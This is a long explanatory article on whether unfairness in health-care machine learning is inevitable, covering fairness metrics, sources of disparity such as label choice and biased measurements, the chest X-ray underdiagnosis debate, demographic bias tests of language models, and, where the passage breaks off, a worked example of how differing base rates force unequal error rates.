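# Are fairness problems in health-care machine learning inevitable, or can they be engineered away?

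## What does it mean to call a clinical algorithm unfair, and who disagrees about what?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of following one written by a programmer. Health systems use it to read scans, predict which inpatients will get worse, and choose who gets into programmes with limited places. A clinical model is a machine-learning system whose output informs a decision about a patient's care or access to care. About seven in ten American hospitals reported using predictive models in 2024.

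Clinical models often work better for some groups of patients than for others. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in machine learning for health, cites chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in under-served groups such as Hispanic women, and genetic risk scores that often predict less accurately for people without European ancestry. Some clinicians and policymakers take findings like these as a reason to hold clinical models back. Others reply that developers can find and correct the causes of these differences, and that patient data could even narrow existing gaps in treatment quality, access and outcomes. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use the word "unfair" for different measurements.

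### From patient data to a decision

Developers train a clinical model on records of past patients. Each record holds features, the information the model may use (age, blood results, an image, the text of clinical notes), and a label, the recorded quantity it is trained to predict. The label is often a proxy for what clinicians care about. For example, the cost of a patient's care may stand in for how much care the patient needs. Training produces a formula that turns a new patient's features into a score, usually a predicted risk between 0 and 1. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score is above it. A clinician or administrator acts on the flag or ignores it.

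*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that warns a hospital's rapid response team about inpatients likely to need intensive care within six hours. If the training records held too few African American patients, the model might miss more of those who were deteriorating, and staff who had come to rely on the alerts would miss them too. If instead a larger share of the alerts for African American patients were false, staff might learn to ignore those alerts. Detecting these two problems requires different measurements.

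In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have a condition that a model is meant to detect. The model flags 320 of the patients, and 160 of those have the condition.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not ill | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, 160 of 800, or 20%. Clinicians more often quote its complement, specificity, which is 80% in this table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 160 of 320, or 50%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition, 640 of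 680, or about 94%. The rates come from a worked example in *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020), with the counts scaled up from 100 patients.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 160 ill patients who were flagged, but different denominators. An ill patient has most reason to care about sensitivity, which is the chance of being found. A nurse answering the alarms sees only flagged patients, and half of the alarms are false. This happens even with a false positive rate of 20%, because the well outnumber the ill four to one, so 20% of the well is as many people as 80% of the ill. Lowering the threshold flags more of both groups, so higher sensitivity generally means more false alarms.

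Calibration concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. In the table, calibrated scores would average 50% among the flagged patients and about 6% among the rest. A model that looks calibrated overall may still be wrong for each group within it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a tool for predicting type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk in White Americans and underestimated it in Black Americans.

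### What has to be equal

A fairness measure compares one of these quantities between groups. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen measures, and Gao and colleagues find no consensus on which to use. The common ones fall into three families. Independence requires that the chance of being flagged be the same in every group. Separation requires that it be the same in every group among patients who are ill, and also among patients who are well. Sufficiency requires that patients with the same flag or score have the same chance of being ill, whatever their group.

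| Family | What must match between groups | Usual name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Share of patients flagged | Statistical (or demographic) parity | Men and women with heart failure are equally likely to get a prediction of hospital admission |
| Separation | Sensitivity | Equal opportunity | An X-ray model misses the same share of true findings in men and women |
| Separation | False positive rate | Predictive equality | Men and women without cardiovascular disease get false alarms equally often |
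| Separation | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Equalized odds | Both kinds of error about asthma attacks are as frequent in poorer children as in richer ones |
| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value | Predictive parity | Black and White patients flagged for readmission return to hospital equally often |
| Sufficiency | Observed risk at each score | Calibration within groups | Predicted and actual hospital deaths agree for both sexes at every score |

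Health researchers seldom use statistical parity, because many conditions really are more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, so a model that flagged men and women equally often would perform worse. A relaxed version of statistical parity compares only patients who are similar in relevant ways, such as age and existing illness.

Two other approaches do not rely on group averages. Individual fairness requires that similar patients get similar scores. The difference between two patients' scores must stay below the distance between their features, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two patients are. Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have stayed the same had the patient belonged to another group. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts hospital readmission from recent emergency visits.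 Frail people make more emergency visits and are readmitted more often. But people in one socioeconomic group may also use the emergency department because they have no primary care doctor, and the model would then overstate their risk. Paulus and Kent regard causal definitions like this one as the most rigorous available, but say that testing a model against them with ordinary patient records requires assumptions that nobody can verify.

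### When a disparity is an injustice

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's performance, or in the care or outcomes patients get. The World Health Organization defines equity as the absence of differences that are "unfair, avoidable, or remediable", so measuring a disparity does not by itself show that it is unfair.

In *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, an editorial replying to Rajkomar and colleagues, Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018) show why the cause of a disparity matters. They imagine an algorithm that spares cancer patients futile treatment by withholding it from those likely to die soon, in a setting where patients from some minorities have survived less long in the past. If those patients' tumours resist therapy for genetic reasons, stopping an ineffective treatment may be appropriate. If earlier patients died sooner because doctors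 treated them badly, withholding treatment from later ones is unfair. The algorithm could make the same prediction in both cases. A third possible cause of poor survival is that patients could not afford transport to follow-up visits.

Treating every patient the same way can produce a disparity. Chakradeo and colleagues describe the fetal growth charts that Danish clinicians use, a simple rule that involves no machine learning and is the same for every mother. The charts are based on Scandinavian births, but babies of Southeast Asian descent are typically smaller. A healthy small baby may therefore trigger extra monitoring, while one that is large for its population may pass as normal, and its mother may miss a referral for diabetes screening.

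Ethicists disagree even about performance differences that favour the worse-off. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend algorithms that perform better for traditionally disadvantaged patients, and argue that moral judgement should not focus on the fairness of an algorithm's decisions. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues instead that any difference in performance needs ethical scrutiny, even one that benefits less privileged patients, though some differences matter more than others.

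### Three aims and two kinds of decision

Rajkomar and colleagues sort fairness goals into equal outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation. Equal outcomes has a weak form, in which both groups benefit similarly from the model, and a strong form, in which both benefit and the existing gap shrinks. They consider this the most important aim and the hardest to check in advance. Equal performance means matching sensitivity (alone or together with specificity) or positive predictive value across groups, all of which developers can calculate before anyone uses the model. Equal allocation concerns only who gets flagged, and therefore who gets the resource, whether or not the flags are correct.

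The aims can conflict in practice. A hospital might predict which patients could go home soonest and send its case managers to them, to prevent delays. If living in a poor or mainly African American neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, the case managers end up helping richer, mostly White patients. This can happen even if every prediction is correct. The example is based on a real case at University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and the hospital's equity committee identified the problem.

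Equal allocation may be the better aim when the labels reflect past mistakes. Suppose doctors used to refer too few African American women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation. A model that reproduces those decisions will score well for accuracy, because the test counts each copied mistake as a correct answer. Equal performance also may not produce equal outcomes if the recommended treatment works less well in one group. Conversely, outcomes can sometimes be equal even when a model performs worse for one group, because clinicians compensate by watching those patients more closely.

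Paulus and Kent instead distinguish between two kinds of decision. In what they call a non-polar decision, the right answer differs from patient to patient, and patient and doctor both want an accurate prediction. One example is whether to take a statin, where a score that is too high leads to needless pills and one that is too low leads to missed prevention. In a polar decision, everyone wants the same answer. Each candidate for a donor organ or a disease-management programme would like to rank high, and nobody wants a high score from a model that screens for child abuse or supports involuntary commitment. Paulus and Kent hold that fairness, as distinct from bias, is an issue only in polar decisions, where patients have competing claims. In non-polar decisions, they think the model only needs to be unbiased, by which they mean that no flaw in its data, design or sampling distorts its predictions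 for a particular group.

This distinction explains some of the misunderstandings in the debate, but it isn't always clear-cut, because polarity depends on how a hospital uses a prediction. As Paulus and Kent point out, doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses and to place people on transplant lists. For the intensive-care alert, polarity also depends on staffing. With plenty of staff, all that matters is whether an alert is right, but when one team covers a whole hospital, every alert for one patient takes attention from another.

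### The case for withholding and the case against

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, makes the bluntest case for holding back. Its *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* says that patient care "cannot be ceded" to a technology "demonstrably prone to serious inaccuracies and biases". In its bill of rights for nurses and patients, the union asks for mandatory testing to show that a tool is safe, effective and equitable before it reaches the market, and puts the burden of proof on those who develop and deploy it. In May 2024 the union's president called for an "immediate pause" on putting AI into health care settings. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* says that the union wants tools that fall short discontinued at once, and that few algorithms, if any, meet its standard.

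Besides bias, the union complains about false alarms, secrecy about how products work, and the replacement of nurses. But Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as open to the possibility that AI could help its members. The union's argument is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing, and does not depend on whether anyone could fix the flaws later.

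Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, argue against seeing fairness problems as "inevitable flaws that should prevent adoption". They used trial records from a system that learned which pain therapy session to offer each patient, and looked for a way to raise average benefit while narrowing the gap between men and women. They count a system as fair when men and women get about the same average reward, a score based on patients' step counts and pain reports. They say their method refutes the view that such problems are inevitable, and that patient data may even help with long-standing gaps in care. They call the worries of clinicians and policymakers legitimate because there is little real-world evidence, but complain that those worries often lead to an "unproductive sense of inertia".

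That phrase about inevitable flaws combines two claims, that developers cannot prevent or correct fairness problems and that hospitals should not adopt tools that have them. A single working correction counts against the claim that all fairness problems are inevitable. But a nurse could agree that every flaw is correctable and still refuse to use a flawed tool until its maker corrects it.

An American expert panel took a position that overlaps with both. In 2020 a letter from Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, whether clinical algorithms contribute to racial and ethnic bias. The agency and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities convened a nine-member panel, which reported in Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues (2023), *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. Algorithmic bias, they write, is "neither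 inevitable nor merely a mechanical or technical issue": developers, users, industry leaders and regulators make decisions that can prevent it. Their five principles ask those involved to

- promote health equity in every phase of an algorithm's life, from framing the problem to retiring the product;
- make algorithms and their use transparent and explainable;
- engage patients and communities throughout, and earn their trust;
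- identify fairness issues and trade-offs explicitly;
- establish accountability for fair outcomes.

The panel also says that nobody should deploy an algorithm before validating it on the population it will affect, and that organisations should switch off unfair ones. It therefore agrees with Gajane and colleagues about inevitability, and its view on the burden of proof is fairly close to the nurses'. The panel relied heavily on public testimony and community feedback because there was little published research.

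### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who argue over whether unfairness is inevitable may have any of four things in mind, and each has different consequences for adoption.

Some unfairness is mathematically unavoidable, because an imperfect model cannot equalise every fairness measure at once when base rates differ between groups. Paulus and Kent call this the "inevitability of unfairness". It is a weak argument against clinical models in particular, since the same arithmetic applies to a doctor who sorts patients by judgement. Paulus and Kent remark that putting a human back in charge only obscures the problem.

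Other disparities may be unavoidable given the data. Hospital staff record fewer vital signs for patients in isolation, so a model may detect their decline less well, and melanoma may be harder to identify in a photograph of dark skin. More records can help when a group is merely underrepresented, but not when the label itself is tainted, because more of the same records repeat the same inequity. Goodman and colleagues call tainted labels the deeper and more insidious pitfall. But it is easy to call a disparity unavoidable too early. Using records from the same trial, Gajane and colleagues found that the difference between men and women changed with the choice of features, so the records alone did not determine its size.

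Institutions can perpetuate gaps in care no matter how good the model is. Gao and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner. A model that reads CT scans is of little use in the rest. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which social inequality shapes the data, the data shape the algorithm, and the resulting care feeds back into inequality. But they say this risk arises when people build and deploy algorithms without examining the underlying biases or updating the algorithms regularly.

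Finally, "inevitable" may just mean common. Researchers have found disparities in imaging, health records and genetics, but most developers do not look for them. One review that Gao and colleagues cite found that only 5% of studies using machine learning to identify conditions from electronic records had assessed fairness. So the frequency of disparities is unknown. A high frequency would be a reason to check every model, but it would not show whether a given disparity can be removed. Rajkomar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers could reach "satisfactory levels" of fairness in practice, but they offered this as a belief and did not say what level counts as satisfactory.

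## Where do the disparities come from, and which can be corrected at the source?

To build a clinical model, developers choose a problem, gather records of past patients, accept whatever instruments and scales produced those records, and pick a label. A disparity can enter at any of these steps, and each calls for a different correction. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review published in October 2026, counted the sources of bias that researchers have reported. Poor representation in the data was the most common, at 38% of instances, while flawed labels made up 19%. But these figures measure how often researchers mention a source, not how much harm it does, and the clearest correction on record concerns a label.

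### Who is in the data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all the patients in the training data. A small group contributes little to that total, so the model can fit that group badly and still have a low total error. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, a 2021 review by Chen, Pierson and colleagues, describes a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and was developed using data from 703,782 adults. Women made up 6.38% of the training data, and the model performed worse for them.

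Adding the missing patients is the natural correction, but developers often can't change the reasons they are missing. People without immigration papers may avoid clinics for fear of deportation. Uninsured Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than privately insured White Americans to have a primary care provider who keeps electronic records. Clinical trials also exclude many people. In one analysis of the trials behind asthma treatment, an estimated 94% of adults with asthma would not have qualified. There is also no easy technical substitute for the missing records. In work cited by Chen and colleagues, training a model first on balanced data and then on the imbalanced set did not solve the problem.

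Some gaps in training data begin with research funding, because no one can train a good model on data that was never collected for lack of money. Cystic fibrosis, an inherited illness, occurs more often in White people. Sickle cell disease is also inherited and about as serious, but it occurs more often in Black people. The National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of clinical research in the United States, spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis as on sickle cell disease.

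Developers need data from patients in every group to test models as well as to train them. Gao and colleagues point out that the public image collections for testing skin-disease models contain no biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. A developer who relies on these collections can't find out whether a model misses such cancers.

The effect of the patient mix in the training data depends on the task, and in at least one careful experiment it was very small. *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* (Thomsen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used data from 101 White and 104 Black Americans with type 1 diabetes who had worn glucose sensors for up to 12 weeks. For each participant, the team built eleven training sets of 100 other people, ranging from all Black to all White in steps of ten percentage points. They trained a neural network on each set and used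 it to predict the participant's glucose an hour ahead from the previous hour's readings.

As the training set went from all Black to all White, the typical error for White participants fell from 2.04 to 2.01 mmol/L, and the error for Black participants rose from 2.05 to 2.06. The two trends differed by 0.04 mmol/L, which is statistically significant (p = 0.02) but tiny compared with an error of about 2. When the team tuned each network on the participant's own earlier readings, the difference shrank to 0.02 and could have been due to chance. One plausible reason is that the network's input already includes the participant's last hour of glucose readings, and glucose over the next hour may follow much the same pattern in both groups.

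In the same experiment, the disparity between children and adults was much larger. Errors were 0.48 mmol/L higher for children, and tuning on personal data reduced the gap only to 0.41. Children made up 40% of the participants, so they were not scarce in the training data. Their glucose may be harder to predict from an hour of readings, in which case adding more children would not close the gap.

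### How their bodies were measured

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the devices overestimate oxygen more often in people with darker skin. Some patients with dangerously low oxygen therefore get readings that look safe.

A clinical model that takes the reading as an input will tend to underestimate how ill these patients are. The problem is worse if the label depends on the same device, for example because staff record respiratory failure only when the reading drops below a cut-off. The model's predictions then agree with the record, and an evaluation shows no disparity because both are wrong in the same direction.

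More records from the same oximeters would help only if the labels came from another source, such as arterial blood samples, and the model could identify patients whose readings run high. The second condition leads to the dispute over giving models a patient's race. The cleaner fix is an oximeter that works on all skin tones, but building one is an engineering task that a hospital's data scientists can't do.

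People can mismeasure patients too. Gao and colleagues mention that staff often record gender identity without adequate training and so misrepresent it. A model's developer sees only a completed field, with no sign of the error.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest needs, assuming that they will benefit most. By industry estimates, such commercial tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. Unusually for outsiders, they could see its inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

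Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

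The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who checked its calibration against cost, which it was trained to predict, would have found very little wrong.

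Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to incur the same costs and get the same score. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the gap was not simply due to lack of cover. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

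To estimate how many people this affected, the team simulated a corrected threshold. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in the one-third of the data the team held out for testing.

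| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked as highest-risk. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. This counts as a loss of accuracy only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients, and its stated purpose was to help people with complex health needs.

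None of the new models came close to the simulated 46.5%, probably because of how the simulation worked. It counted the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which is information no model has in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, although some White patients below the threshold must also have been sick. The 26.7% is the better guide to what a new label can do.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the software's scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%.

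The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", without any special statistical technique or fairness constraint in training.

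This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that a disparity in a clinical model can be corrected at the source. But the 84% measures a change in how patients rank on existing records. The study did not enrol anyone on the basis of the new scores or measure whether Black patients became healthier, and it kept the programme's assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. Someone also had to look for the flaw before it could be corrected. The industry's usual checks had missed it because a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, judged them by how well they predicted cost.

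### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Two members of the same team helped conduct a 2021 study of knee pain, in which changing the label worked differently. Black Americans with osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, report much more knee pain than White Americans, even when X-rays show similar damage. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or the X-ray grade may miss something. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. The cause of the pain affects treatment, since a surgeon can replace a damaged joint but can do nothing about stress.

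The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. Conventionally, they would have trained it to reproduce the radiologists' grades, and it would have missed whatever the grades overlook. They had 36,369 observations from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the network on data from 2,877 of these people and tested it on data from the other 1,295.

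In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than others on a pain questionnaire. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. The prediction also accounted for more of the gap between poorer and richer patients (32%, versus 16% for the grade) and of the gap by education (30% versus 8%). Apparently, a good part of the pain that the grade didn't explain was visible in the knee.

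The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial and income group. Recognising Black patients from their X-rays and guessing a higher pain score for them could not explain this result, because it would not help to distinguish patients within the same group.

They also varied the training mix, which mattered far more here than for glucose. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. The difference from glucose is likely because these networks had to learn from the images which features of a knee go with pain, and they could not learn features that those images rarely contained.

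To estimate how the new measure could affect knee replacement, the researchers treated patients with both severe pain and a severe grade as likely candidates for surgery. When they replaced the grade with the network's severity score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide. Like the care-management study, this one did not test a change in care, so it doesn't show whether the additional patients would have less pain after an operation. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not determine which features it was using.

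The two studies suggest a rule of thumb, which is to choose labels that reflect the patient's condition more directly than the health system's judgement. Spending and radiologists' grades both depend on that judgement, while chronic conditions and reported pain are closer to what the patient experiences. These labels are imperfect too. A chronic condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it, so a count of diagnoses will still understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

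### When the test shares the flaw

Both label studies could compare a model's scores with a measure other than the label it was trained to predict. Chest X-ray research has mostly lacked such a measure, so researchers dispute what its best-known finding means.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 images. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the image shows none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with disease whom the model labels "no finding", which is one minus sensitivity.

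In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The models also tended to mark healthy people as ill less often in the groups with more missed disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models selectively label under-served patients as healthy, since a model that was merely noisier for these groups would make more errors of both kinds. In the smallest collection, from a research hospital that admits only patients whose illness it is studying, the models instead missed more disease in men and in people over 80, though the estimate for the over-80s rested on only 37 healthy images.

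Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that this experiment can't establish underdiagnosis by the models. They separate three ways in which patient groups in a dataset may differ:

- population shift, where the groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age;
- prevalence shift, where disease is more common in one group than in another;
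- annotation shift, where the labels are wrong more often for one group, for example because doctors overlook its illnesses.

Prevalence shift can produce a disparity even if every label is correct. In the Stanford collection, 7% of images of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% for those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. A model learns that young patients' images are more often clear, so a single threshold clears more young patients, both healthy and ill. This causes more missed disease and fewer false alarms among them, the combination Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct such disparities by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, because a given pattern on an X-ray still indicates the same disease in every group.

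Annotation shift is much harder to deal with, and the standard test may not detect it. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, but doctors missed it in 20 of them and recorded "no finding". A model that copies the doctors will miss the same 20. If the test labels come from the same records, the model's measured sensitivity will be 100%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. A better model that finds all 100 cases will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. A biased model may therefore look fairer than an unbiased one. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the only effective remedy.

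Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, which was another source of error. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own readings, the software scored only 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding" on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had written that their labels "may already contain the same bias" as clinical care, that nobody had checked the labelling software separately for each group, and that the disparities probably come from the data rather than the choice of algorithm. Bernhardt and colleagues dispute the inference from an unequal error rate to a cause, without suggesting that the models are fair. They are right about the inference, and the cause matters because a new threshold would correct a disparity produced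 by differences in prevalence but would not help a mislabelled group. In the example above, however, mislabelling makes a good model produce extra false alarms in the neglected group, and the chest X-ray models produced fewer. Differences in prevalence therefore explain the measured pattern better than a fair model tested on bad labels does, though doctors' omissions could also have contributed.

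The cause of a disparity may make no difference to the patient. An ill 19-year-old whom the model places at the back of the queue waits just as long whether the cause is a difference in prevalence or something else.

The pattern persists in more capable models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a newer kind of system that learns from both images and text. On the Boston collection, the underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues would have predicted roughly this result, since the labels and the differences in prevalence remained.

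### What the record leaves out

Gaps in a patient's record can cause a disparity even when the patient's group is well represented. Gao and colleagues report that patients with low incomes have more missing measurements, partly because they have less access to care. A model then has less information about these patients, as it does with the vital signs of patients in isolation.

A model may also learn from gaps in the data. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which the circumstances of a test predicted three-year survival better than the patient's physiology did. A doctor who orders an unusual test is often worried, so a model that uses these circumstances partly predicts from doctors' attention. If doctors tend to worry less about some group of patients, they order fewer tests, and the model may treat the absence of tests as a sign of health.

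Statistical methods can estimate some missing values from recorded ones. They generally assume that patients with and without a measurement are alike once the recorded information is taken into account, which is doubtful when the value is missing because nobody took the patient seriously. The sound correction is to take the measurement. For some subjects, that would mean collecting data almost from scratch. For instance, clinical records seldom include the menstrual cycle, although there is evidence that it affects many aspects of health.

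Records may also lack the information needed to notice a disparity. The national health databases of Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can use them to measure, and then correct, differences in how well a model works for different ethnic groups.

### Language models and a patient's stated identity

Disparities in the output of large language models are harder to trace to a source. These models learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, including writing by people with prejudices. They have no clinical label that a developer could replace and no list of patients to rebalance. Chen and colleagues mention an early example, in which researchers asked a language model trained on scientific articles to complete clinical notes about violent patients. Its completions sent White patients to the hospital and Black patients to prison.

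Researchers usually test these models by writing a short case, changing only the words that describe who the patient is, and comparing the answers. Because the medical facts are identical, differences in prevalence or past diagnoses between real groups of patients can't explain a difference in the answers, as they could with the chest X-rays.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) first reported the largest of these tests in a preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They used a language model to write 500 emergency department cases, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. Each case had one version that didn't mention the patient's identity and 23 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, transgender or rich. Nine models answered four multiple-choice questions about every version, giving 432,000 answers in total. The questions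 covered how urgent the case was, what further tests to do, whether to admit the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. Urgency ratings hardly changed, and only two of the nine models showed significant differences, of about 3%. The models were more likely to recommend advanced scans for richer patients and no further tests for poorer ones. Recommendations for mental health assessments varied most. GPT-4o's score for recommending one was 73.3% higher for homeless patients than when the case gave no identity, and 40.6% higher for transgender men. A few groups got fewer of these recommendations, with one small model making them about 8% less for Arab and Asian patients.

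A larger version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. It again tested nine models, but with 1,000 cases in 32 versions each, which produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) from Mount Sinai, where the work was done. Half of the cases were real this time, TechTarget reports. Cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often drew recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and those labelled as rich still drew more recommendations for advanced imaging. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article that summarises the results, says that the patterns held for all nine models after correction for multiple comparisons, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified them.

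*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also reports persistent biases against people with certain combinations of identities in emergency triage. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance influenced the answers, and education did so less often. The biases differed by model. Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients, while Baichuan was the most likely to leave out ethnic minorities when generating teaching cases.

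The models in the preprint included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi 3.5, all released in 2024 and since replaced by newer ones. The percentages are therefore out of date for the models a hospital would buy now. We don't know whether the bias has shrunk since then, but larger models in the preprint's sample were no less biased than small ones, which is some reason not to assume that it has.

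A difference in answers is also not always an error, because the version without an identity is a baseline, not a correct answer. A good doctor might admit a homeless patient sooner because that patient has nowhere to recover after discharge. It is much harder to think of a medical reason to scan a rich patient but not a poor one with the same symptoms.

Correcting this at the source would mean finding, among billions of passages, the ones that taught a model to connect homelessness with mental illness. These tests do not attempt that, but they need no outcome data or access to the model's internals, so a hospital can run one on a product before signing a contract, using its own cases and the patient groups it serves.

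## Does mathematics make some unfairness unavoidable?

If a condition is more common in one group than in another and a model sometimes makes mistakes, the groups will differ on at least one common fairness measure. This is true even if developers have correct labels, instruments that work on everyone and plenty of records from every group. The proof uses only the counts of ill, well and flagged patients.

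### Two groups with different base rates

The model in the earlier worked example flagged 160 of 200 ill patients and 160 of 800 well ones. Suppose the hospital also uses it for a second group of 1,000 patients, of whom only 100 are ill. It again flags 80% of the ill patients, and half of the patients it flags are ill, so by these two important measures it works equally well for both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
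| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Well patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Well patients in total | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

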